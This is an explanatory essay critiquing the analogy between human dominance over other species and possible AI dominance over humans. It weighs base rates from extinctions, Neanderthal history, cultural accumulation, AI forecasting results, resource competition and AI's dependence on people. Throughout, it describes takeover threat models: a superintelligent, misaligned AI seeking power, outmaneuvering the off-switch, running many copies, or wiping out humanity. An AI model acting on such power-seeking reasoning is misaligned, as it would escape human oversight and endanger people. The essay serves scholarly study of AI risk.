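# Critiques of the human-dominance analogy for AI

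## The argument from human dominance

According to the human-dominance argument, artificial intelligence could gain the kind of power over humans that humans have over other species. Tigers and gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on what people decide. The usual explanation is that people are more intelligent. If so, machines far more intelligent than people might one day decide what happens to people. This is one of the shortest arguments that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

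The argument from human dominance is about as old as computing. In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, predicted that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities and that people should expect them "to take control". *If We Succeed* (2022), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, gives the reasoning behind this prediction: intelligence gives humans power over the world and other species, humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence, and so humans face the problem of keeping power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves.

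People still argue this way. In October 2026 the physicist Max Tegmark told an interviewer that superintelligent AI would be a new species, and asked whether humans would remain masters of the Earth after it arrived, according to the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026). In a broadcast interview with Elon Musk the same month, humans beside future AI were compared to chimpanzees beside humans, according to the Chinese outlet 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026).

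### How its proponents state it

Russell opens chapter 5 of *Human Compatible* (2019) by observing that around ten million years ago the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans. This went badly for the gorillas: "Their species has essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow." Russell coined the term *gorilla problem* for the question of whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. He thinks they can. He traces the danger to the standard way of designing AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective, and proposes machines that stay uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them.

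In the TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2015) puts more weight on how small the original difference was. Bostrom compares Kanzi, an ape who had learned 200 symbols, with the physicist Edward Witten. Only about 250,000 generations separate the two from their last common ancestor, too few for evolution to have built complicated new machinery. Relatively minor changes to the brain must therefore account for the difference between using broken-off tree branches and building intercontinental missiles. A chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man, pound for pound, but its fate depends more on humans than on other chimpanzees.

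Bostrom then considers the reply that people could always switch off a dangerous AI. He asks why chimpanzees and Neanderthals never flicked "the off switch to humanity", though they had reasons to. He answers that humans are "an intelligent adversary", able to foresee threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent machine would be better at this.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), calls this argument the "second species" argument. It holds that humans control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. It predicts that AIs will eventually be better at both, and that if they don't want to obey, humanity may end up as "only Earth's second most powerful 'species'". Ngo takes the argument seriously but admits that this short version relies on vague concepts, and so defends a longer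 one with four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves; those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; the goals will be misaligned, meaning that they aim at outcomes people don't want; and the AIs will gain control of humanity's future.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the shortest version in *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024). Its one premise is that AGIs (artificial general intelligences, AIs that match or exceed people across the board) would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and its conclusion is "That's scary." Carlsmith calls this "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as an "intuition pump", a picture that brings a judgment to mind quickly. He tends to use it when he has two sentences to explain AI risk. With a third, he might add that humans could not stop superintelligent AIs whose goals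 conflicted with theirs.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out reservations about the analogy with human dominance. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they never controlled the fate of mice. Carlsmith thought it mattered more that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas humans will control much of the process that produces AI. The report then makes a separate six-premise argument about incentives, misaligned objectives and power-seeking, from which Carlsmith first estimated about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, and later more than 10%. None of the six premises mentions animals, so refuting the gorilla comparison does not refute the argument behind these estimates.

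### The premises

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has tried to write the argument out properly. Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, give one reconstruction, and the group's *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* contains a tidier one. In substance the tidier version runs:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because humans have superior abilities to think and to coordinate.
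2. If another "species" appears with abilities superior to those of humans, it will come to dominate humans in the same way.
3. AI will in effect be such a "species".
4. Therefore AI will dominate humans.

The steps follow from one another well enough. Most of the trouble is in the words.

In the AI Impacts reconstruction, humans "dominate" other animals in the fairly modest sense that humans usually get their way when both want the same land. The term "cognitive abilities" is much less precise. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any human but doesn't dominate anyone, so the argument needs to specify which abilities matter. Carlsmith means a cluster of abilities, such as planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, which people exercise with the help of inherited culture and technology. Premise 1's mention of coordination also matters. If humans came to dominate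 partly by working together in large numbers, then an AI that merely reasons better than any one person has not yet matched what humans did.

The word "species" is in quotation marks because nobody thinks AI is a species in the biological sense. According to InternetUA, Tegmark defines a species as something that can maintain its own complexity and copy itself, a definition that machines could meet.

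It is also hard to say from the four steps whether domination would be a catastrophe, because none of them concerns what the AI wants. Musk and Tegmark both expect superintelligent AI to have the upper hand, but they describe different outcomes. Musk suggests that AI might have little interest in ruling people, much as people mostly leave chimpanzees in the forest alone, 快科技 reports. Tegmark points out that people keep horses, which they find useful or simply like, and kill ants that get in the way. The other AI Impacts version concludes that the future would lose most of its value, a stronger claim than domination that needs a further premise about goals. Ngo's longer argument includes that premise, and Carlsmith's possible third sentence includes it as a condition, introduced by "if".

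### What a precedent can show

People who cite the human case often use it for different purposes. They may want to show that losing control to a more capable intelligence is *possible*, or they may want a *base rate*, a starting estimate of how often such encounters end in domination. Or they may think the case reveals a *mechanism*, a causal process that will operate again when AI is the more capable party.

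The easiest claim to support with the example of human dominance is that an AI takeover is possible. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) addresses the objection that the theory of computational complexity, which studies how much computation problems require, limits real-world intelligence too severely for any AI to take over the world. It replies that humans are a physically possible intelligence and have themselves come close to taking over the world. This one example is a good reply to anyone who thinks the idea absurd, but it doesn't settle whether a takeover is likely.

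A base rate depends on both the number and the choice of cases. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's remark that there is no "good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. A track record needs a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is to end the same way. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that the usual comparison has "a sample size of 1". The post, which carries a warning that it is "underinformed musings", considers other pairs of animals and finds that chimpanzees live alongside lions and leopards without dominating them, and are killed fairly often. AI Impacts adds that elephants are much cleverer than moths but have not obviously dominated them.

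The choice of cases can change the estimate substantially. Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook formula for estimating a rate from very few cases, puts the chance of a further success at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *s* successes in *n* trials. With no cases, that gives 1/2. Counting only humans over chimpanzees, as one success in one trial, gives 2/3. Adding chimpanzees over leopards and elephants over moths as two failures lowers it to 2/5. These numbers are worthless as forecasts about AI, but they show that the estimate falls below 1/2 only if the moth case is included, and the formula doesn't determine whether it should be.

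The forum post draws a different lesson from the leopards. There seems to be a qualitative divide between humans and all other animals, rather than a general tendency for cleverer animals to win. This shifts the discussion from counting cases in which the cleverer animal wins to explaining the human case. The post calls it "a genuinely open question" whether a similar divide lies between humans and future AI.

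Bostrom's off-switch argument is an explanation of this kind. It holds that whoever can foresee an opponent's moves and prepare for them keeps control. If that is how humans became dominant, the sample size hardly matters, just as one bridge collapse is reason enough to worry about every bridge of the same design if engineers know why it fell. The argument also works without the comparison to animals. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the chains of reasoning behind opposing views on AI risk, records a pessimistic chain in which a vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent beings, so people can neither control it nor bargain with it. The study found that chain six times, from four speakers, and a chain that also relies on AI having misaligned goals fourteen times, from twelve speakers. In that sample, at least, most of the pessimists' reasoning did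 not rest on the intelligence gap alone.

The writer Mike Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, complains that the comparison supplies "a picture of helplessness" and leaves out which capacities would put humans in that position. Someone still has to explain what the machine can do and how that would give it power over people who may resist. This criticism seems right about the bare comparison but less fair to Bostrom, who names a capacity, foresight, in his talk but says little about how it gave humans control over chimpanzees in particular.

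Because these uses are separate, an objection can defeat one without affecting the others. If human dominance would rarely recur in reruns of evolution, the base rate would fall sharply, but human dominance would still prove that such dominance is possible. If foresight contributed little to human power, Bostrom's mechanism would fail, but some other mechanism would have to explain that power, and AI might or might not share it. Carlsmith's point that humans can steer the design of AI is mostly a reason to keep AI out of the animals' reference class, since an AI that escaped human control could still use foresight to outmaneuver its makers.

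### Neanderthals: "sometimes" or "by default"

A July 25, 2024 exchange in the comments on a post by Carlsmith (2024), *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, shows how easily two of these uses are confused. Matthew Barnett had explained why he worried less than most about a violent AI takeover. He argued that war is costly and may fail, that everyone else, including other AIs, would have a motive to fight back, and that an AI could instead grow rich legally by selling its labor. Barnett stressed that none of this assumed AIs would be weak or would share human values.

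Erich Grunewald replied that the same considerations had applied to *Homo sapiens* and the Neanderthals. Violence was harmful to the humans too, the Neanderthals had every reason to fight back, and no single human was in charge, with humans probably often fighting one another. The Neanderthals still went extinct, which Grunewald attributed largely to human actions. He added that the analogy was neither perfect nor conclusive.

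In reply, Barnett accepted as clearly true that when two populations live alongside each other, the less intelligent one *sometimes* dies out through competition and violence. He said he had argued against the claim that, unless the two are aligned in values, the more intelligent population *by default* comes to pursue goals that lead to the other's extinction. He took that second claim to be a popular view among people worried about AI.

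Grunewald's example shows that the costs of war do not guarantee safety, since those costs existed and one side still vanished. But a single extinction cannot show that extinction is the default outcome. That would require many cases or a mechanism, and the Neanderthal example alone provides neither. It may not even be a clear case of a more intelligent population winning, because Barnett also thinks the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent is rather weak.

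Barnett agreed that AI is risky, but held that the "sometimes" claim has fewer concrete policy implications than the "by default" claim. His argument was about violence, and in the same thread Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the costs of war do little to reassure someone who fears any AI takeover, including a peaceful, lawful one that leaves AIs with nearly everything. Premise 2 of the numbered argument is only that the more capable party will dominate, so it also covers the peaceful case.

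Ngo also uses "by default", but for a different claim with different support. In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo argues that the goals of advanced AIs will by default be misaligned, because human desires are complex and nobody has adequate tools for shaping what an AI wants. This claim is about how engineers build AI, and it does not depend on the history of humans and Neanderthals.

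### Which premises the objections attack

The main objections to the human-dominance argument target different premises. One, against premise 1, is that human power grew over a very long time from cumulative culture (knowledge and tools that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent). Critics such as Vinding (2020) also use this objection against premise 2, and *Chimps, Humans, and AI* calls the human-chimpanzee gap "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". Another objection to premise 2 is that AI does not fill the human ecological niche (the resources and conditions a population lives on and how it uses them), so it may have no need to push humans aside. The objection that AI depends on infrastructure that people run challenges premise 3, at least if a "species" has to be able to maintain and copy itself, as Tegmark's definition requires. Critics who see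 AI as a product or descendant of human culture also reject premise 3, because on their view AI would not be a rival species.

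## What made humans dominant, and how long it took

According to Premise 1, humans are dominant because of their superior abilities to think and coordinate. If intelligence generally brought dominance, the most intelligent species in each habitat should dominate it. The animal kingdom doesn't follow this pattern, as AI Impacts illustrates with elephants and moths, and *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* illustrates with chimpanzees and leopards.

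A comment under that post offers one reason, the Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 to explain why animals often settle contests without serious fighting. Two animals meet over a resource worth *V*. A "hawk" fights for it, and a "dove" gives way to a hawk. On average, two doves get *V*/2 each and two hawks get (*V* − *C*)/2 each, where *C* is the harm the loser suffers from injury. If *C* is larger than *V*, the population settles at a mix in which a fraction *V*/*C* are hawks. For example, if the harm is four times the value of the resource, a quarter of the animals are hawks. The formula doesn't include intelligence, and an animal too stupid to back down may even beat a clever one that works out that it is better off yielding.

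The game assumes that each side can hurt the other about equally, which was not true when hunters with spears and fire faced mammoths. So the game helps explain why cleverness usually gives an animal so little advantage, but not why humans gained so much from it.

Readers of the post variously attributed the divide between humans and all other animals to knowledge that builds up over generations, weapons better than any claw, stored food and artificial shelter, or cooperation in very large groups. The choice matters for AI. For example, one commenter argues that a species either accumulates knowledge or doesn't, so AI cannot repeat the transition humans made and can only accumulate knowledge faster.

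### Culture and the long delay

The case for accumulated knowledge rests on how long humans took to become dominant. *Homo sapiens* has existed for very roughly 300,000 years, with brains about as large as today's. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, after some 96% of that time had passed. Writing is about 5,000 years old and industry about 250. If large brains were enough, humans should have become dominant as soon as they had them. The writer David Chapman, quoted by a commenter under the forum post, goes further. He says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that the gains since the industrial revolution almost certainly owe nothing to higher innate intelligence.

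The economist Brad DeLong, in *Would You Have Bet on the East African Plains Ape*, estimates that perhaps 400,000 humans were alive 75,000 years ago, even counting Neanderthals and other populations that interbred with modern humans. Lions outnumbered them about four to one, and elephants about forty to one. DeLong thinks an intelligent visitor at the time would have considered humans a marginal species. Today people and their domestic animals make up 96% of the mass of all mammals.

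Genes changed during this period too. Philip Koop, commenting on DeLong's essay, describes work from David Reich's laboratory that found no genetic variant that everyone carries today and nobody carried 50,000 years ago. It also found that human evolution sped up about 3,000 years ago, in the Bronze Age. This order of events is consistent with the view that genetic change followed cultural change, but doesn't prove it.

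The anthropologist Joseph Henrich set out the best-known version of that view in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). The philosopher Joseph Heath summarizes the argument in a passage that DeLong quotes. Humans stand out in intelligence, language, cooperation and culture, but had only about 80,000 generations to evolve all four. It would be a remarkable coincidence if each had evolved separately in that time, so one small change to primate behavior probably produced them all. Intelligence is unlikely to have come first, because big brains use a great deal of energy and make childbirth deadly, and the benefits of fire and a few stone tools would have been far too small to make up for that.

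Henrich argues that imitation made humans dominant. Human children copy procedures without understanding them, which allows a toolmaking routine to pick up small improvements over generations until it is more complicated than anything one person could have devised. Children copy successful people and the majority, so customs spread through whole groups, and groups with cooperative customs do better against their rivals. Once there is a large stock of know-how worth learning, a bigger brain becomes a net advantage because it can learn more of it, so on this account the big brain is partly a result of culture.

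A commenter under the forum post recounts Henrich's supporting cases, which include chimpanzees that outdo people on some tests of working memory and European explorers who died in places where hunter-gatherers managed well. The most telling cases are isolated societies that lost complex technologies such as boats after their populations fell below a critical size. Their brains had presumably not got worse, but they no longer had enough people to keep the knowledge going.

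Another of DeLong's commenters points out that the theory doesn't explain why humans became such keen imitators when other primates did not. The delay argument also proves less than Chapman wants. It compares humans with earlier humans who had similar brains, so it can reveal the effect of whatever changed in between but cannot show that the brain was unimportant. Human brains have about three times the mass of chimpanzee brains, and since the two lineages split around six million years ago, humans have evolved language, teaching and much else. Chimpanzees had the same 300,000 years and did not develop farming. Kanzi, the ape in Bostrom's talk, had human teachers but learned no more than a few hundred symbols.

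Chapman also puts the start of human power too late. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Zach Freitas-Groff, 2023), a collection of historical base rates for AI risk, uses an estimate that half of all megafauna species (the largest land animals) died out shortly after humans reached them, between about 40,000 and 4,000 years ago. Many of those humans were hunter-gatherers, who had plenty of culture but no farms or factories.

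To become dominant, humans most plausibly needed both a brain able to sustain culture and a very long time to build that culture. This weakens any version of the human-dominance argument in which a better brain brings power by itself. It is a much weaker objection if the AI starts with that culture already built.

### Power and the people who use AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the point about culture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think comparisons of intelligence between species are too ill-defined to be useful, and that we should worry instead about power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. They regard AI as another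 such tool, so they think it should be compared with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably grow indefinitely, but they disagree with people who fear superintelligence about where to intervene. By their account, these pessimists expect very capable systems to acquire great power whatever anyone does, and so try to give the systems good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop capable systems from acquiring that power, through audits, monitoring, restricted access and fail-safes.

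This is a good answer to someone who thinks that capability turns into power automatically. But "people using AI" are stronger than AI alone only if the AI they use acts in their interest and they improve on what it would do without them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess a human can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but argue that few real-world tasks are like chess. They think that in many tasks chance limits how well anyone can do, and that people are already close to that limit.

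They back this by predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction is relevant to Bostrom's argument because he attributed human dominance to foresight. If world events are mostly unpredictable beyond what good human forecasters manage, a superintelligent adversary would have less of an edge than the off-switch argument suggests.

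By late 2026 AI had caught up. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in forecasting a wide variety of events, for the first time, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported. Metaculus also runs a direct comparison between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero is a tie:

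| Round | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero (*p* = 0.935). Professionals still held the top four individual places, but only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

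Whether this refutes the prediction depends on its wording. Narayanan and Kapoor said AI would not *meaningfully outperform* trained people, so a tie is consistent with their prediction. They also specified geopolitics, while the typical questions listed in *FutureEval Spring Results* were about Tesla's deliveries and OpenAI's stock-market filing. The Cup is a clearer win for AI, but over individual entrants rather than an organized team. The bots' score of −0.26 doesn't yet show whether chance sets a ceiling that good human forecasters have almost reached. If it does, the bots should level off near zero; otherwise, they should keep improving.

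Forecasters disagree about how far AI has come. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI likely matches superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this, saying that the company's client work has not shown language models to be equal to superforecasters, though the sample is small. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but that nobody yet knows how well this applies to other kinds, such as conditional questions ("if this party wins, how likely is a crash?"). Conditional questions are closer to what a planner needs to answer, but a planner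 can also make things happen, and no forecasting contest measures that ability.

### Whether AI skips the delay

Humans displaced their rivals slowly. The megafauna died out over tens of thousands of years, and Neanderthals lasted for thousands of years after modern humans arrived in Europe. This does not by itself show that people would have a long time to respond to AI.

Humanity's slow rise did not help the mammoths, however, because they could not notice the trend and act together on it. People can, but that advantage helps little if AI's rise takes years instead of millennia.

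There are good reasons to expect AI to become dominant faster than humans did. Humans had to build their culture from nothing, whereas a language model begins with a large part of what people have written down. A commenter under the forum post doubts that anyone could have got much out of such a model in 1950, even with today's computers and code, because there was no internet to train it on. Here the cultural explanation of human power makes AI look *more* threatening, because humans have already done the slow work of building up that culture.

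Copying is another shortcut, because a human expert takes 20 to 30 years to train, while a trained model can run on as many computers as its owner has. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They estimate that about 200,000 instances of OpenAI's model GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025, shortly after its release. They conclude that once AIs are smart enough for a million copies to take over, a million copies will soon be running.

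The figure of 200,000 happens to match DeLong's estimate of how many anatomically modern humans were alive 75,000 years ago. Neither population controlled the world, so numbers alone aren't enough for dominance. Yudkowsky and Soares put little weight on the comparison with a civilization, since they doubt that one AI instance will ever be much like one person. They add that today's instances don't all work together, though companies run groups of agents in parallel when they want the best performance.

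A difference in speed alone could matter a great deal. One reader of the forum post imagined being awake for only one day a month while everyone else lived normally. After a few of those days, the world would be bewildering, even though nobody else had become cleverer. If AIs collectively worked thirty times faster than people, people would be in that position. So even if accumulation cannot begin twice, that may offer little protection.

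Narayanan and Kapoor make the best argument on the other side. They separate the invention of a technology from its use, and expect the use to take decades. For example, factories got little extra productivity from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, because owners first had to redesign buildings, jobs and production lines around it. Much of what organizations know is also unwritten, so a model cannot learn it by reading. New knowledge in medicine or economic policy requires experiments on people, and societies will limit how much anyone can speed these up.

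The human delay thus had two parts, building up knowledge and putting it to use. AI skips most of the work of building up knowledge, but it may still need time to put that knowledge to use. The electrical comparison may overstate this wait, because an AI, unlike a dynamo, can help redesign the factory.

### Counting the extinctions

Freitas-Groff uses the history of species to try to estimate what share of existing species die out because a newly capable one arises, then takes the result as a starting estimate for the chance of human extinction after superhuman AI arrives. Over fifty years, the estimates range from 0 to 67%, with a weighted arithmetic mean of 6.69% and a weighted geometric mean of 0.524%.

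The highest figures come from humans alone. But other apes are also intelligent and, as far as Freitas-Groff knows, have driven nothing extinct. To reflect this, Freitas-Groff divides the human figures by the number of great ape species (8) or primate species (450), or by the number of genera, the next grouping up (4 and 72). Before any adjustment for speed, this gives:

| What died out, or may | Humans alone | Averaged over great apes | Averaged over primates |
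|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34.1% | 4.26% | 0.08% |
| All mammal species, projected over 100 years | 15.9% | 1.99% | 0.04% |

Invasive mammals provide some further cases because they too bring new abilities into an ecosystem. Each mammal predator introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced herbivores had no effect.

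The two means differ so much because the estimates span several orders of magnitude. The largest values mostly determine an arithmetic mean, while very small values affect a geometric mean as much as very large ones. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean of the estimates in the first row of the table (50%, 6.25% and 0.11%) is 18.8%. Freitas-Groff computes geometric means from odds, which here are 1, 0.067 and 0.0011. Their geometric mean is 0.042, or a probability of about 4%. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next-lowest value.

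The estimates also depend on how fast AI would act. Freitas-Groff gives half the weight to the assumption that AI would act no faster than a biological species. Under that assumption, the extinctions modeled on the human record fall to zero over fifty years. The other half goes to measuring time in computations instead of years, in which case AI would get through the equivalent of all human history up to the extinctions within the fifty years. For the share of resources that a newly capable species takes over, the same weighting cuts the mean from 12% to 6%. The body of the document gives fifty-year extinction means of 8.24% and 0.907%, slightly different from those in its summary. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and invites readers to change the weights.

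The division by 8 or 450 matters most, and we can't tell from the arithmetic whether it is right. It makes sense if gorillas and lemurs are fair examples of what happens when a more intelligent species appears. If humans crossed a divide that no other primate crossed, the other primates are not failed cases of the same event, and only the first column counts. The figures in that column are far more alarming, but they all come from one species.

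## Competition for resources and dependence on people

Humans wiped out other species mostly by hunting them or by taking their food and land. Neanderthals and modern humans hunted the same game on the same land. AI needs electricity, chips and sites for data centers rather than food, so a critic can accept this history and still doubt that it applies to AI. On this view, premise 2 fails because AI would occupy a different ecological niche.

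The objection rests on the principle of competitive exclusion, which holds that two populations that use the same limiting resource in the same way cannot coexist indefinitely. The Soviet biologist Georgii Gause demonstrated this in 1934 by putting two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, into one flask with one food supply, where one species died out. In *The Limits to AIs*, the chemist Ugo Bardi retells the experiment and warns that the principle's application depends on what counts as the same niche. Trees and grass both live on sunlight, and trees usually win by shading the grass, but grass survives above the treeline, where trees cannot grow.

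Bardi expects people and AIs to divide land in a similar way. Both would use sunlit land, people for crops and AIs for solar panels. But panels work best in deserts, where few people live, and Bardi estimates that 30 to 40% of the Earth's ice-free land suits people much better than panels. In the long run, AIs would put most of their panels in space, where sunlight delivers 1,360 watts per square meter continuously, compared with about 200 at the best sites on the ground.

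This picture is only partly hopeful, because Bardi also expects AIs to mine most of the remaining minerals, which would leave a smaller human population with less technology. Also, trees cannot live above the treeline, but solar panels still produce some power in cloudy countries, so an AI with enough panels to spare could cover those countries too.

### The Neanderthal precedent

If niches matter this much, it also matters which past encounter AI most resembles. A reader of Freitas-Groff's base rates suggested that people facing AI are more like Neanderthals facing *Homo sapiens* than like mammoths or lions, because AI and people would compete for more of the same resources than people and elephants do. A commenter on the forum post *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* counts perhaps a dozen upright, highly social human-like species over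 several million years, of which one is left, and expects people to go extinct as *Homo habilis* did if AI ever competes with them ecologically.

Freitas-Groff broadly agreed with the reader about niches but found little support for a high extinction rate. Climate change seemed to explain most of the extinctions, and some populations disappeared by interbreeding with *Homo sapiens*, which Freitas-Groff did not count as extinction. That left Neanderthals as the only plausible case, so perhaps one of about 18 *Homo* species (5.6%) died out because of *Homo sapiens*. This is close to the average Freitas-Groff had already reached for species in general.

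Neither count is very good. *Homo habilis* vanished more than a million years before *Homo sapiens* appeared, so modern humans cannot have displaced it. Many of the 18 species also died out too early to meet *Homo sapiens*, and including them understates how dangerous such meetings were. Bardi lists four other human species that were alive 50,000 years ago and are now extinct: Neanderthals, Denisovans, *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo luzonensis*. The rate is one in four if *Homo sapiens* caused only the Neanderthals' extinction and four in four if it caused them all, but four cases with disputed causes are weak evidence for any rate.

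Even the Neanderthal case is less clear than it once looked. According to *Contextualizing wild cereal harvesting at Middle Palaeolithic Ghar-e Boof*, the diets of Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped, and both ate substantial amounts of wild cereals and their relatives. This counts against the old theory that Neanderthals died out because their diet was too narrow. An earlier study, covered in Discover's *Neandertals on a stick*, was even titled "Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion".

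*Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* finds that the land suitable for Neanderthals held steady or grew while their numbers fell. It suggests that scattered groups were stuck in worsening regions such as Iberia, unable to reach better land or find mates elsewhere. It adds that nobody has substantiated direct fighting between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*, though the mere presence of *Homo sapiens* may have kept Neanderthals out of the best places. IFLScience reported that a team led by the anthropologist Ariane Burke modeled the period from 60,000 to 35,000 years ago and concluded that climate and direct competition could not fully account for the Neanderthals' extinction.

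The genetic evidence on why Neanderthals died out is mixed. The Heidelberg Academy of Sciences and Humanities' *Late Neanderthals in Europe originated from a single population* describes a genetically uniform population that shrank drastically between 45,000 and 42,000 years ago, and suggests that low diversity and isolation contributed to its extinction. Archaeology's *Genomes of Europe’s Last Neanderthals Analyzed* describes other genomes that came from interconnected communities and showed no sign of recent contact with modern humans.

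Interbreeding may still have mattered elsewhere. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) shows how small groups of modern humans, arriving repeatedly, could have absorbed the Neanderthals without violence or a competitive advantage. Live Science says decades of research point to a "perfect storm" of causes, including inbreeding, modern humans and rivalry among Neanderthal groups.

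Competition with *Homo sapiens* probably contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction, but their population was already small and in trouble. There are eight billion people today, and they cannot disappear by interbreeding with machines. These differences make the Neanderthals a weaker precedent for human extinction. Competition with AI could still be severe, depending on how much AI takes of the resources people use.

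### How much AI takes now

Electricity is the clearest case of a shared resource. Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Consumption by data centers built for AI rose by 50%. The whole world used 28,600 terawatt-hours that year, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centers accounted for about 1.7%.

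The IEA first projected that data centers would use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, around 3% of world demand. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects roughly 1,000 under governments' stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026; Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). If growth continued at that pace, which nobody is predicting, data centers would use as much electricity in the early 2050s as the whole world did in 2025.

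For now, this competition is among people. A data center that gets a grid connection ahead of a factory serves paying customers, and people own both. New data centers also don't always leave other electricity users worse off. The IEA says that new demand can raise electricity prices where supply is tight but lower them where there is spare capacity, because more customers share the cost of the grid. Towns have also begun to resist new data centers.

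### A worked example

A simple model shows how far a separate niche protects people. The numbers in it are invented, purely as an illustration. Ecologists use the Lotka-Volterra competition model to describe two populations that each have a capacity, the size they would reach alone, and that each take up some of the other's room. Suppose humans (*H*) have a capacity of 100, AI (*A*) has a capacity of 200, and each unit of either costs the other 0.2 units of room. Then:

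d*H*/d*t* = *r*₁*H*(1 − (*H* + 0.2*A*)/100)

d*A*/d*t* = *r*₂*A*(1 − (*A* + 0.2*H*)/200)

The growth rates *r*₁ and *r*₂ affect how fast the populations change but not where they end up. Growth stops when *H* = 100 − 0.2*A* and *A* = 200 − 0.2*H*. Putting the second equation into the first gives 0.96*H* = 60, so humans settle at 62.5 and AI at 187.5. Humans lose more than a third of their numbers but survive.

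If AI's capacity rises to 600 and the overlap stays at 0.2, a full-sized AI population takes up 0.2 × 600 = 120 units of human room. Humans only had 100, so they die out. The tipping point is an AI capacity of 500. Each unit of AI takes up the same amount of human room as before, but there are more units.

The result changes if AI depends on people. Suppose AI's capacity is always twice the human population, because people have to run the machines, and humans have no other effect on AI. Then *A* = 2*H*, so *H* = 100 − 0.4*H*, and the human population settles near 71 and AI's capacity near 143. AI cannot outlast humans in this case because its capacity falls to zero if they disappear.

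AI that depends on people can still greatly reduce their number. If each person could sustain 20 units of AI instead of two, humans would settle at 20 and AI at 400. If AI could sustain *S* units without human help, plus two for each person, the human population would be (100 − 0.2*S*)/1.4. This reaches zero at *S* = 500, the same point as when AI didn't need people at all. So a slight overlap in resource use doesn't protect people from a large AI population, and they lose the protection of AI's dependence if AI stops needing them.

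### Why AI might need people alive

Yudkowsky describes losing to a powerful AI as at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. AI Impacts replies that if this happened today, the AI would have doomed itself, because it would still depend on people. People run the power plants and make the parts that keep them going. GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on, last about five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in history, with only a few important firms at each step, scattered around the world. Much of the necessary knowledge is in engineers' heads, and other organizations have struggled to copy it.

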